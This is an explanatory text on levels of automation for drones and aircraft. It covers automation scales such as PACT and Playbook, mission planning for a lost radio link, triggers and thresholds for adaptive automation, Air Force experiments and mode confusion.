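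| Column | Leak drone | One level higher |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 6: the computer filters and ranks what it displays | 7: it displays only a sign that the program is running |
| Orient | 4: the computer analyses and predicts, and the human interprets | 5: the computer interprets as well, with the human as backup |
| Decide | 2: the human ranks the options, with the computer as a tool | 3: both rank them, and the human's ranking takes priority |
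| Act | 3: the computer acts after approval | 4: it acts unless the human vetoes it within a set time |

The average of 6, 4, 2 and 3 is 3.75, which rounds to 4. At level 4 in the act column, the drone would begin a second pass by itself unless the operator stopped it, and the real drone never does that. Proud and colleagues warn that the same number has different costs and training needs in different columns, so such an average has no clear meaning.

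The engineers chose a level for each function by answering a questionnaire, which had 35 questions for the decide column. Half of the questionnaire produced a trust limit, the highest level at which people would trust the function, and the other half produced a cost/benefit limit, the level that would best repay the expense of building it. The team designed to the lower limit. If a function had a trust limit of 3 and a cost/benefit limit of 5, they would build it at 3 or try to raise the trust limit through test projects and training.

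An earlier version of the questionnaire combined everything into one score. The engineers split it because a cheap and capable function is useless if the crew will not rely on it, and one they trust may still cost too much. They also reversed the direction of some questions so that a person who wanted a certain answer could not get it by ticking "high" on every question.

The questions can favour opposite levels, as time pressure during ascent shows. Some decisions must be made in milliseconds, too fast for a person, which favours a high level. But there is no time to ask the ground for help with a situation that the programmers did not foresee, which favours a low one. Overall, ascent functions came out more autonomous than those for other phases of flight, and "decide" functions came out least autonomous in every phase.

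Proud and colleagues attribute the low scores for deciding to NASA's history of leaving most decisions to people. Their questionnaire builds in some of that history because it includes a question about how autonomously the function has worked so far. A function that people have always performed scores low on that question, partly because nobody has tried automating it. The team had not yet calibrated the scoring, so a 5 from the questionnaire did not necessarily match a 5 on the scale, and the results could only rank functions against each other.

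The trust limit also measures something different from reliability. Training can increase operators' trust in a function without any change to its software. Under the procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues, some of that added trust would count as a danger, because it may be complacency.

### Levels for nested control loops

The stages divide a task by the kind of mental work it involves, but a task can also be divided by how far ahead each part requires planning. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) describe a drone as three nested control loops. The innermost, motion control, keeps the aircraft stable. The next, navigation, gets it to its waypoints on time and keeps it out of forbidden areas. In the outermost, mission and payload management, someone watches the sensors and decides what the drone should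 do. A fourth activity, checking the health of the drone's systems, takes place alongside these loops at irregular intervals.

An outer loop works only if the loops inside it work. An operator who has to fly the drone by hand has little attention left for its route, and even less for its cameras. Cummings and colleagues blame numerous crashes of the Predator, a US military drone, on operators who prioritized the loops wrongly or had too much to attend to. One person can therefore hardly control several drones unless the inner loops are highly automated.

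They assigned a level to each loop in nine earlier experiments and recorded the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively. They shortened the ten-level list to six by joining levels 4 and 5, which can be nearly identical in practice, and levels 7 to 10, where they said the human can take no action. That is too strong for level 7, where the operator may still be able to reverse the action. Seven of the nine cases appear below, with words replacing the level numbers. "Consent" covers levels 4 and 5.

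| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no aids | Manual | Manual | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Consent | Manual | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Manual | Consent | 2 |
| Combat drones | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Search munitions | Computer alone | Consent to exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
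| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Computer alone | Consent | 12 |

The table omits motion control because the computer handled it alone in all nine cases, so the comparison cannot show how that loop's level of automation affects capacity.

The number of vehicles per operator rises with automation, but the type of vehicle changes as well. Tomahawks and search munitions fly one way at high speed, leaving the operator little time or fuel to do more than set goals. Each missile probably needs less attention than a surveillance drone would at the same level. Cummings and colleagues call their levels approximate because they assigned them afterwards to studies done for other purposes. In most of these studies, expert observers judged whether the operator's performance was acceptable, so the standard varied too. The table supports the claim that operators can handle more vehicles when they have help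 with navigation, but it doesn't support predicting how many they can handle at a given level.

Loops and stages can also be combined, because each loop has its own sensing, analysis, decisions and actions. With three loops and four stages, a full profile of one drone would have 12 entries. Cummings and colleagues rated only the decision stage of each loop, which fills three of them.

### Degree of automation

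Profiles are informative but hard to compare, and researchers who want to relate automation to human performance need a way to say which system is more automated. They use the term "degree of automation" for the total amount, which increases with higher levels and with later automated stages. Automating the choice of an action therefore adds more to the degree than automating a comparable share of the sensing. Wickens (2017) uses the idea in a model of trade-offs in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and defends the approach against doubts about its value in design.

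When Airbus connected collision avoidance to the autopilot, the action level rose and the decision level stayed the same, so the degree of automation rose. Systems are harder to compare when one has a higher level than the other at one stage and a lower level at another.

Endsley and Kaber's table has three such pairs: levels 3 and 4, levels 6 and 7, and levels 7 and 8. If each function scores 0 points when the human does it, 1 when both do and 2 when the computer does, level 8 scores 6 points and level 7 scores 5, but levels 3 and 4 tie at 3 points and levels 6 and 7 tie at 5. If later functions count for more, as the idea of degree requires, level 8 still has a higher degree than level 7, but batch processing (level 3) has a higher degree than shared control (level 4), and blended decision making (level 6) has a higher degree than a rigid system (level 7). This happens with any weights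 that increase from monitoring to implementing.

The definition of degree does not specify the weights. They don't matter for these three pairs, but a system with very high automation of analysis and slightly lower automation of action than another system could rank above or below it, depending on the weights chosen. Comparisons by degree of automation are most reliable when one system's level is at least as high as the other's at every stage.

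### Where the stages run together

Parasuraman and colleagues knew that dividing a task into separate stages was a simplification. In most real tasks the stages depend on one another and overlap in time, so it can be unclear which stage's level a tool should raise.

Before giving an instruction, controllers can use a "what-if" function to check whether it would cause a conflict. Save classifies this function as analysis. But a controller uses it while deciding, perhaps three or four times, and each answer may suggest the next instruction to try, so there is no clear point where analysis ends and decision begins. The leak drone's second pass is similarly hard to classify, because flying it is an action but its only purpose is to acquire information. Proud and colleagues chose Boyd's model partly because it includes this kind of feedback, in which a decision leads to a new observation rather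 than a final act.

Filtering is harder to assign to one function, because a computer that discards an image has in effect decided that the operator need not respond to it. The leak drone's filter fits the recommended pattern of high automation early and low automation late if it is rated as acquisition. But it is close to level 10 if it is rated as a decision, because the computer acts on thousands of images without telling anyone. Both ratings are defensible, so a designer who wants the system's authority to look modest can choose the acquisition rating.

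The stages also may not describe what operators do. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can fail to match what happens there. The stages are easiest to defend when the work stops between them, as when a leak report waits on the screen for an answer. They are harder to defend when a pilot corrects for gusts, because the sensing, judging and moving all go on at once.

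## Setting levels during mission planning

A profile such as the leak drone's records what a designer intends. Many systems can run the same function at more than one level, so someone has to choose a level for each flight. Choosing before take-off gives people time to think and to write down their choices, but they don't yet know what will happen during the flight.

### From a list of functions to a loaded plan

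Planners begin by listing the functions that the flight needs, and the list can be long. *Ground Control Station Embedded Mission Planning for UAS* (Damilano, Guglieri and colleagues, 2013) describes planning software for the Sky-Y, an Italian demonstrator drone. ("UAS" stands for unmanned aerial systems, or drones with their ground equipment.) The mission plan covers routes, taxiing, landing gear, sensors, targets, radio frequencies, data links and the transfer of control between ground stations.

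Only some entries in a mission plan need a level of automation. If the plan has the camera photograph a valve at the tenth waypoint, the planner has already decided what to photograph. But if the camera is to photograph any leak along the way, that decision has to wait until the flight, and the planner must settle who will make it.

The planner also has to know what each vehicle can do. A US patent, *Mission planning system for vehicles with varying levels of autonomy*, describes a team in which an armed unmanned helicopter receives only the general task "Zone Recon", while a small hand-launched drone needs waypoints. The patent's "levels of autonomy" are levels of ability, which determine how detailed the orders must be but not which actions need a person's approval.

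The planner then gives each open decision a level and adds conditions and limits. A condition specifies when the level applies or changes, and a limit restricts what the machine may do at that level. For example, a drone permitted to fly round a storm has much less freedom if it must stay within five kilometres of the pipeline than if it may go anywhere.

Damilano and colleagues use the ten-level list for this step and also apply it to the planning itself. They put planning at level 1 if the operator types in every waypoint, at levels 2 to 4 if the computer checks each leg as the operator enters it, and at level 5 if an algorithm produces a whole route for approval. They reserve levels 6 and 7 for new routes that the drone calculates in flight. Returning to base on low fuel is at level 6, so the crew can veto it. Level 7 suits a mode in which the drone follows whatever its camera is tracking.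 The operator authorises the mode once, and the drone starts each new route without further approval and reports it to the ground.

Finally, the crew checks the plan, loads it and briefs the people who will supervise the flight. The early history of Global Hawk shows why the check matters, and why approval gives little protection when people can't read the plan. Damilano and colleagues report that planning one mission for the first versions took nearly nine months. Operators also could not add waypoints in flight, so the original plan had to include enough to cover every area of possible interest. In one accident, a bug in the planning software set a taxi speed of 155 knots (287 kilometres an hour), and the aircraft suffered extensive damage. The operators missed the error, which was very hard to catch because the interface displayed status reports in hexadecimal code.

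### PACT and the Cognitive Cockpit

From the late 1980s, researchers considered a "safety net" for fighter pilots that would take control temporarily if a pilot blacked out or lost track of which way was up. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in a 2002 conference paper, *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, that the idea of overriding the pilot "proved hard to sell". Under the Cognitive Cockpit, a three-year research programme of the UK Ministry of Defence, pilots would instead decide in advance what the computer could do, so that even its automatic actions would follow the pilot's earlier instructions.

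The programme's scheme for this is PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). It has six levels, each of which applies to one task.

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Automatic | Act by itself | Can interrupt |
| 4 | Direct support | Act on its own advice unless the pilot revokes it | Can revoke the action |
| 3 | In support | Give advice, and act if authorised | Accepts the advice and authorises the action |
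| 2 | Advisory | Give advice | Decides whether to accept it, and acts |
| 1 | At call | Give advice if asked | Keeps full authority |
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing | Keeps full authority |

The levels fall into three modes. Level 0 is the commanded mode, levels 1 to 4 are degrees of the assisted mode, and level 5 is the automatic mode. The assisted levels are named after the British Army's terms for kinds of support between units, which the designers expected military users to understand quickly.

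Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Even at level 5, PACT lets the pilot interrupt an action that has already begun, whereas the ten-level list leaves unclear whether a person can do so. In the programme's demonstration scenario, the computer starts an automatic manoeuvre to evade a missile, and the pilot interrupts it with a last-moment manoeuvre of his own.

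Taylor and colleagues call this idea contractual autonomy, borrowing "contract" from aircrew slang in air defence. The pilot agrees to a default level for each task and to the circumstances in which it may change. The pilot can keep a set of preferred defaults, choose levels during pre-flight planning, and change them in the air. The pilot can also agree to rules by which the computer changes them.

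The paper's example is the release of chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses enemy radar. The default is level 5, so the computer releases chaff as soon as it detects a suitable threat. In some circumstances, such as when less than 30% of the chaff is left, the contract allows the level to drop, but only to 4, 2 or 0. In the scenario it drops to 4, so the display reads "About to Chaff" and the computer releases chaff if the pilot accepts or does nothing. The paper doesn't explain the threshold, but a wasted release presumably matters more when little chaff is left.

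A display lists the pending, active and completed tasks with their current and permitted levels, and the pilot can call up the terms of each contract. For the flight home, the scenario's pilot has set flares at level 3 and the choice of a new route at level 2. He has also agreed that flares will go to level 4 if the computer infers that he is disoriented.

Agreeing in advance helps because an unconscious pilot cannot consent. However, the pilot must then give informed consent during planning, which is also difficult. A pilot who accepts 40 contracts at a desk may understand each one and still not foresee how several will operate together under attack. "Contract" is also a loose term here, because only the pilot can agree, and the rest of the arrangement is a set of rules that programmers wrote.

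The evidence for the scheme is a demonstration at Farnborough in March 2001, for which a test pilot flew the scenario repeatedly and successfully. The flights are good evidence that one skilled pilot could use the levels in a working system. But they provide little evidence that pilots in general would choose suitable levels before a flight, because the team had written the scenario and knew which threats would appear.

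### Permissions and checklists in a Canadian drone crew

Fighter pilots decide alone, but a large military drone may have several operators who need permission from someone outside the crew. Canada's defence research agency, Defence Research and Development Canada, encountered this problem in the mid-2010s while helping the armed forces prepare to buy such a drone. It ran trials in a simulated control station with six crew members. They often lost track of the situation, and they neglected the rules of engagement and the laws of armed conflict when attacking targets.

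The agency responded with the Authority Pathway, a display that takes the crew through the steps of an attack and shows which ones are complete. The crew must get permission twice from a tasking authority, the person or headquarters that assigned the mission. They first complete a checklist to confirm the target's identity, then ask for permission to use force. After estimating the harm to civilians and planning the strike, they ask for permission to release the weapon. The crew commander sends each request with its completed checklist. The tasking authority can grant the request, or refuse it and mark the checklist items that are missing or inadequate.

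The researchers used PACT to describe how much of this work the software should do. They divided the attack into ten steps and analysed 19 decisions within them. For the decision about whether a location was free of friendly forces and neutral people, they listed ten features and gave each a level.

- **Level 2.** Six features warn the crew about people near the location, gather the data behind those warnings, put the results on a map and support the crew's judgement. The crew still decides whether the area is clear.
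- **Level 3.** Four features calculate possible next moves, display the checklist for the attack, carry out a strategy that complies with the rules once the operator authorises it, and require confirmation of any change in settings.

They thought that some decisions, including weapon release, should probably stay with people for the foreseeable future.

The agency chose PACT over other scales because its descriptions were simple and clear. It found the levels useful for understanding how crew and machine should relate, but not always practical for designing the system. One possible reason is that level 2 covers both a map and the data processing behind it, so the number gives a programmer almost no guidance on what to build. Another is that one of the agency's level 3 ratings is doubtful, because a computer that only calculates possible moves is giving advice, which is level 2 in PACT.

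PACT also covers only two parties, a pilot and a computer. In the Authority Pathway, an operator may have no right to authorise an action until a tasking authority hundreds of kilometres away approves it. A step can therefore be at level 3 between the operator and the software, while PACT has no level for the more important permission between the two people.

### Four tasks with separate settings

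A US Air Force project defined separate levels of automation for four tasks of an operator who supervises several drones: allocation (which drone gets which job), route planning, imagery analysis and weapon control. *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control* (2005) describes the project's test bed, a simulated control station. The developers already had software that could plan missions without human help, and they knew from other programmes what people need when they plan by hand. For each task, they built the manual and fully autonomous extremes first, then combined features of both to make the intermediate levels.

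A planner could therefore let the computer draw the routes while keeping weapon control manual. But some combinations would work badly. If allocation were automatic and route planning manual, the operator would have to draw three new routes each time the computer reassigned three drones, probably at a busy moment. Each setting looks reasonable by itself, but when they are combined, nothing limits how much work the computer can create for the operator.

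Researchers built such test beds to find out which arrangements people could manage. Inknowvation, a database of research awards, lists an Air Force project that also aimed to test adaptive levels of automation for several drones, so that operators would keep meaningful tasks and a manageable workload. Another award listed there was for a proposal to connect such a test bed to Playbook, a system in which operators give instructions without choosing a level.

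### Calling a play

Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams*, took the idea from team sports. A quarterback in American football calls a named play, which sets a goal and the acceptable actions for each player, and the players adapt it to what happens on the field. The project was part of a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which wanted one person to control at least five combat drones. According to Miller and colleagues, drones then flying in Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers each.

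A play works only if the operator and the software share a description of what it contains. Playbook stores this description in a task model, a tree in which each large task branches into smaller ones. "Ground attack", for example, must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. Flying in begins with take-off and may include assembling the drones before they head for the target. Suppressing the enemy's defences is optional, but a plan that includes it must use artillery, a decoy or an extra attack.

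The operator calls the play, names the target and adds as many instructions as they like. Planning software checks whether the instructions are feasible and fills in the rest, such as the route. A separate program makes small adjustments during the flight. An operator with plenty of time before take-off can specify almost everything, while one who is also flying an aircraft may name only the play and a target.

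Each instruction leaves the software fewer plans to choose from. In the model, drones making a ground attack may or may not assemble first, and they may suppress defences by any of three methods or not at all. These choices alone give eight versions of the attack. If the operator rules out decoys, one of the three methods, six versions remain. If the operator also insists that the drones assemble first, three remain.

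A play describes the machine's freedom more precisely than a level does. "Level 4" would let the operator object to the software's plan but wouldn't indicate which plans to expect. But someone has to build the task model first, and the operator has to remember what each play allows. An operator who forgets that "ground attack" permits decoys delegates more than they intended with that short command.

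Miller and colleagues let a Playbook operator require the software to get permission before it takes particular actions or uses particular resources. This is management by consent applied to part of a plan. PACT can work alongside plays, since Taylor and colleagues let a pilot set a level for a single task or a whole play.

### A mission sheet and a lost radio link

Suppose a planner prepares the following sheet for the leak drone, using PACT levels. All the details are invented.

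| Function | Level | Conditions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting thermal images | 5, automatic | Applies throughout the flight | Stores every discarded image |
| Avoiding other aircraft | 4, direct support | Operator has 5 seconds to revoke | Climbs or descends by at most 100 metres |
| Weather detours | 3, in support | A proposal lapses after 2 minutes | Stays within 5 kilometres of the pipeline |
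| Emergency landing | 2, advisory | Computer recommends a site when the battery falls to 25% | Recommends only three approved fields |

At 14:00 the computer detects a storm 15 minutes ahead and proposes a detour to the north. Twenty seconds later, before the operator has answered, the radio link fails. Only the image sorting continues as planned. The proposal lapses at 14:02, and the drone, which has no permission to turn, flies into the storm at 14:15. If another aircraft approaches in the meantime, the drone announces a climb to an operator who cannot receive the message, waits five seconds and climbs. When the battery falls to 25%, the computer recommends a landing field, but the operator cannot order the landing.

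Without a link, a drone at PACT levels 0 to 3 does nothing new, because a person has to act or authorise the action, while at levels 4 and 5 it goes ahead. A planner who wrote "reduce all levels if the link fails" as a precaution would therefore give every decision to someone the drone cannot reach. The Cognitive Cockpit team faced a similar problem with pilots who could no longer respond. They planned to raise the recovery of the aircraft to level 4, which works like level 5 when the pilot cannot revoke anything. Damilano and colleagues propose a level 6 veto for a drone that replans because it expects to lose its link, but the crew can use the veto only while the link still works.

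The usual remedy is to plan a route for the drone to fly if it loses contact. Damilano and colleagues consider such routes essential, along with "safe crash points" where a drone with a severe failure can come down with as little damage on the ground as possible. The planner could add "If contact fails for 60 seconds, return to base" to the sheet. This gives the drone a destination but doesn't specify whether it may go round a storm on the way, or land in one of the three fields if the battery won't last. It also doesn't cover what the drone should do if the operator approved the northern detour five seconds before the link failed. The drone could complete the detour or turn for home, and either choice would follow one of the operator's instructions.

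A partial failure is harder to handle. If only the drone's transmitter breaks, the drone still receives the operator's commands, but the operator sees none of its announcements. At level 4 the drone would then treat silence as permission, although the operator had no chance to object. Designers can prevent this by having the ground station acknowledge each message automatically and starting the five-second countdown only once the drone receives the acknowledgement. The operator could still miss the message, because the acknowledgement confirms only that it reached the screen.

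A better sheet would have a second level for each function, for when the link is down. Image sorting would stay at level 5. Aircraft avoidance, weather detours and emergency landings would rise to level 5, within the limits already on the sheet, so the drone could land by itself but only in an approved field. The planner would also have to decide what happens when the link returns. Suppose contact resumes at 14:20, when the drone is halfway round the storm on a detour it chose itself. If weather detours went straight back to level 3, the drone would no longer have authorisation for the path it was flying, and it might turn back towards the storm while the operator was still working out where the drone was. The sheet should keep weather detours at level 5 until the drone has finished the one it is flying.

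## Changing levels in flight

A mission sheet covers only the conditions its planner expected. When the flight meets other conditions, the operator can change a level through the controls, or software can change it automatically.

### From the stick to the mission plan

L-3 Unmanned Systems' US patent *Vehicle control system including related methods and components* describes a ground station that lets operators switch drones between six control modes during a mission. The last column of the table below compares each mode with the one above it.

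| Mode | What the operator commands | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full manual | Control surfaces and engine | Nothing |
| Directional | Turns and climbs, with a joystick | Freedom to bank or slow down beyond safe limits |
| Vector | A heading, speed and altitude | Continuous steering |
| Changeable route | A route, which they can replace after launch | Direct choice of each heading |
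| Fixed route | A route loaded before launch | Changes to the route in flight |
| Assignment | A route to fly or a moving target to follow | Choice of which drone goes |

Suppose the leak drone's operator wants to fly it around the storm. With the joystick, they can weave between clouds but can do little else until the drone is clear. If they command a heading and an altitude, they can look away for a minute or two but must look back before the next turn. If they enter a new route, they can leave the drone alone for the whole detour, but it will fly the same path even if the storm moves.

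A drone also needs rules for which command takes priority. In FAS's *Vehicle Control and Autopilot Requirements*, a page of briefing notes, "directed" commands such as a new heading or a return to base override the preprogrammed flight, and manual commands override both. A computer on the ground can land the aircraft in manual mode by sending the same commands as a control stick, so this mode does not guarantee that a person is flying.

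The L-3 system can also return a drone to the mission that its operator interrupted, but the drone has to rejoin the route at some point. If the operator takes over after waypoint 10, steers round a storm and hands back control near waypoint 14, the drone could fly back to waypoint 11, which is inside the storm, or continue from 14 and leave three waypoints uninspected. Before handing back control, the operator needs to know which it will do.

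Changing modes also has to be quick. O'Hara and Michelson, in *An Adaptive Automation Approach for UAV UI Concept Development*, report that early Predators apparently required 22 keystrokes to turn on the autopilot. An operator in trouble might reasonably keep flying by hand.

The US Air Force's FLEX-IT project tried to make it easier to change levels in flight. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) describes an interface that let operators move between stick and throttle, intermediate commands, and spoken "plays" like those in Playbook. Nineteen drone operators who saw storyboards and a demonstration rated it promising. One intermediate control, the "noodle", was a flexible line ahead of the drone on the map, which the operator bent into the desired path with the stick. Operators usually needed less than a minute to set a path, and the researchers estimated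 that this saved 90% of the attention needed to fly it by hand. That figure is a comparison with estimated flying times, so it doesn't show that operators used the saved time well.

### Adaptable and adaptive automation

Automation is adaptable if the operator changes its level and adaptive if the system does. The controls described so far are adaptable. PACT allows both kinds of change.

The main argument for adaptive automation is that operators who most need help have the least time to ask for it. They may also not notice that they need it. In a US Air Force thesis, *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance*, Miller (2013) cites research in which people overestimated their own abilities. But an unrequested change can surprise an operator who is already busy. Adaptable automation avoids this surprise but gives the operator another task, managing the levels.

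As a compromise, the system can recommend a new level and the operator can accept or reject it. This is management by consent applied to the level itself. It keeps the operator in charge, but adds a decision to the excessive workload that the change is meant to reduce.

An adaptive system needs a trigger, a condition that makes it change the level of automation. Ruff and Calhoun list four kinds: critical events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology and models of the operator's thinking. Designers can also combine them.

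An event trigger might raise the level of automation for weather detours when a storm comes within 20 minutes of the drone. Engineers can test such a rule easily, but it doesn't depend on whether the operator is coping. O'Hara and Michelson propose, but did not test, a more gradual version for combat drones. As a threat becomes more urgent, an "executive" program would inform, then prompt, then warn the operator, and finally turn the aircraft itself. It would stay within limits the operator set during mission planning, and would still need consent for key tasks such as clearance to use weapons.

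Performance triggers compare an operator's speed or accuracy with an expected value. They respond to results that matter for the mission, but only once the operator has become slow or inaccurate. Poor results can also come from a lack of skill or effort, which more automation may not fix. Operators can also distort the measurement by accident. Miller reports that many participants in earlier studies ignored a difficult, top-priority image task and focused on frequent tasks that needed only a click. Their quick clicks typically kept the level of automation low while performance on the image task suffered.

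Physiological triggers use signals such as heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They can provide a reading even when the operator has nothing to do, which a performance trigger cannot. The difficulty is interpreting it, because an operator's heart rate may rise from fear or from climbing the stairs. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, point out that a controller can infer mental states only indirectly, often from weak signals. ("HCPS" stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people and computers jointly control physical equipment.)

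A predictive model can raise the level of automation before the operator falls behind. For example, it can forecast an overload if four drones will reach a storm in the same minute. However, a model based on an average operator would give an expert unnecessary help and a tired beginner too little.

### Why one threshold is not enough

Adaptive systems that use continuous measurements work in a loop. They measure the operator's state, compare it with a threshold, and switch the level if necessary. After a switch, they announce the change and hold the new level for a while before they can switch again. The comparison is difficult because changing the level also changes the next measurement.

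Suppose a system rates workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds, and its high level of automation lowers the rating by 15 points. Without this help, the rating would be 75 for the first 30 seconds and 62 after that. The table compares two designs that both start at the low level. One uses the high level whenever the rating is above 70 and the low level otherwise. The other switches to the high level when the rating is above 70, switches to the low level when it is below 50, and otherwise keeps its current level.

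| Time | One threshold (70) | Two thresholds (70 and 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 75: switches up | 75: switches up |
| 10 seconds | 60: switches down | 60: stays high |
| 20 seconds | 75: switches up | 60: stays high |
| 30 seconds | 60: switches down | 60: stays high |
| 40 seconds | 62: stays low | 47: switches down |
| 50 seconds | 62: stays low | 62: stays low |

The single threshold causes four switches in 30 seconds, although the operator's work hasn't changed. Automation lowers the rating, so the system withdraws the automation, and the rating rises again. This would continue as long as the underlying workload stayed at 75.

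Two thresholds prevent the problem if the gap between them is large enough. Let U be the upper threshold, L the lower one, and d the amount by which the higher level reduces the rating. When the system switches up, the rating is above U, so the next rating is above U − d if the work stays the same. The system will not switch straight back as long as

U − L ≥ d.

The gap in the example is 20 points and the reduction is 15, so the condition holds. If the lower threshold were 62, the gap would be 8 points, and the rating of 60 would send the system back down.

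Measurement errors require a wider gap. If each rating can be wrong by up to n points in either direction, the gap must be at least d + 2n. With errors of up to 4 points, the gap must be at least 23, so the lower threshold must fall from 50 to 47. But operators then keep the extra automation longer than they need it, which gives them more opportunity to become complacent.

A minimum holding time is a cruder solution. If the system had to hold each level for a minute, the single-threshold design would switch only once a minute, but it would still oscillate. The hold would also delay help if the workload rose just after the system switched to a lower level.

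Miller's thesis tested a different safeguard, a running tally. Participants supervised several simulated drones in the ALOA test bed, the Air Force control station where each task has its own level of automation. They planned routes, watched for red aircraft, clicked on warning lights and counted green diamonds in images. Only the image task changed level. At the low level, the computer listed eight possible counts. At the medium level, it also recommended one. At the high level, it displayed only its recommendation and accepted it after 20 seconds unless the participant responded sooner.

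The computer compared the time each task took with an expected time, such as 6 to 9 seconds for clicking on a red aircraft. A slow result added 1 to a tally and a fast one subtracted 1. The tally started at 2. The level rose when the tally reached 5 and fell when the tally reached 0. After each change the tally returned to 2, so one unusual result could not reverse the change.

A second version gave important tasks more weight. Route planning and allocation counted 6 points, red aircraft 5, and images and warning lights 1 each. The tally started at 4, and the level rose at 8 and fell at 0. One slow response to a red aircraft could therefore raise the level, since 4 + 5 = 9, and one fast response could lower it. The weights made the system respond faster to important tasks, but they removed most of the protection against rapid switching.

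The results fit this arithmetic. Miller divided 32 participants into two groups, each using one version, and every participant completed three 15-minute trials. The level changed about 7.8 times per trial with the weights and 4.2 times without them. Accuracy on the image task did not differ significantly between the groups, at 69% with the weights and 68% without.

Participants who used the weighted version reported less surprise at the automation's actions, even though it switched more often. Operators may mind frequent changes less if the changes follow from something they consider important. But surprise was the only one of 12 workload and questionnaire scores that differed significantly, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

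### The Air Force experiments

Miller's study was part of a series on the same test bed, most of which Ruff and Calhoun summarise. In the first experiment on adaptive automation, the level of automation for an image task either stayed fixed or changed with participants' performance on five kinds of task. Participants did better on the image task and on other tasks when the level adapted. They also preferred the adaptive level and felt that it reduced their workload.

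The system raised the level more often than it lowered it. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that automation at the high level improved performance, which made the criteria for lowering the level harder to meet. Participants therefore tended to stay at the level where complacency was most likely. In the next experiment, the researchers made the level easier to lower than to raise. Participants spent more time at lower levels and were still faster and more accurate on the image task than with a fixed level.

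These two experiments left open why changing the level helped. It might have given people support when they needed it, or any change might have kept them alert. To find out, the researchers divided 24 participants into two groups. For one group the level changed according to performance, and for the other it changed on a timetable, at a frequency taken from an earlier study. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

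This result considerably weakens the case for performance triggers, because a timer doesn't require measuring the operator. The result is inconclusive, though, because the sample was small enough to miss a moderate difference, and the performance-based system switched significantly more often, so the groups differed in more than timing. Ruff and Calhoun recommend a yoked design, in which each person in the timed group receives the same changes as a partner in the performance-based group. Any remaining difference would then depend on whether the changes matched the person's own performance.

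Another experiment compared adaptive and adaptable automation with the same participants. With adaptable automation, where they set the image task's level themselves, they did slightly better on a separate task of spotting changes but took slightly longer over the images. Choosing a level may keep people alert but take time, which would explain both differences. The differences were small, so neither arrangement was clearly better.

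Highly extraverted participants chose the highest level, at which they had to respond only to veto a recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose the medium level, which required their consent. If this pattern holds more widely, the level of adaptable automation used on the same mission will depend on who is on duty. That might suit each operator, but it would make the system's behaviour harder for the rest of the crew to predict.

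The type of task may also matter. Miller cites a 2005 experiment by Kaber and colleagues in which people doing a simulated air traffic control task made better use of adaptive automation for actions than for decisions. The Air Force experiments used adaptive automation only for an image task, so their results may not apply to changes in who controls the flight path.

### A test bed and a calculation from 2025 and 2026

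In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) studied changing levels of automation in a simulated fighter cockpit. In their test bed, STAR-SKY, pilots had to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles under three arrangements. In the first they flew without assistance, and in the second they could turn on an autopilot. In the third, an AI system recommended taking over heading and altitude, and the pilots could accept or refuse.

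| Measure | No assistance | Pilot-activated autopilot | AI recommends takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Workload, out of 20 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that dynamic allocation improves performance and reduces mental demand. But about 17 of the 24 percentage points gained in performance came from adding an ordinary autopilot, and the AI's recommendations added only about 8. The pilots also flew the arrangements twice, both times in the order shown, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The paper doesn't report the number of participants or any significance tests. It is more useful as a description of the test bed than as evidence for adaptive control.

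Hajnorouzi and colleagues tried to calculate how much authority automation needs, using the example of a car following another on a single-lane road. They ran a psychological simulation of a driver and used its responses to build a simpler model with 13 states. They then treated driving as a game in which the automation tries to prevent a collision, while the driver and the surroundings can do anything the model allows.

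Software searches for a strategy that wins this game against every allowed response. If it finds one, the automation has enough authority for that situation. If it doesn't, designers can make the driver model more accurate or give the automation more actions, such as braking as well as warning, and run the search again. Designers could therefore give the automation very little authority at first and add only as much as safety requires.

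The resulting controller has three modes. It normally leaves the driver alone, gives a hint if the gap or the time to collision falls below a warning threshold, and takes over the braking if either falls below a lower, critical threshold. A separate "safe" threshold defines when the hazard has passed. At one point in a simulation, the driver chose to accelerate, but the controller slowed the car instead.

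The guarantee applies only if real drivers behave like the 13-state model. The study had no human participants, and the researchers had not yet used their procedure for correcting the model when the full driver simulation exposed an error. With this method, the main uncertainty is therefore how accurately the model represents the driver, rather than which level to choose.

### Mode confusion

Any change of level can cause mode confusion, in which the operator believes the system is in one setting when it is in another. Suppose weather detours on the leak drone move from consent to a timed veto while the operator is reading a message about another drone. The next proposal looks familiar, so the operator leaves it for later, which would have been sensible when the drone needed consent to turn. This time the drone turns when the veto period ends.

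A crew's mistake about what the automation is controlling can be fatal. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco, expected the automatic throttle to maintain their speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had selected an unsuitable autopilot mode and then pulled the thrust levers to idle, which caused the automatic throttle to stop controlling speed. The aircraft became too slow and hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

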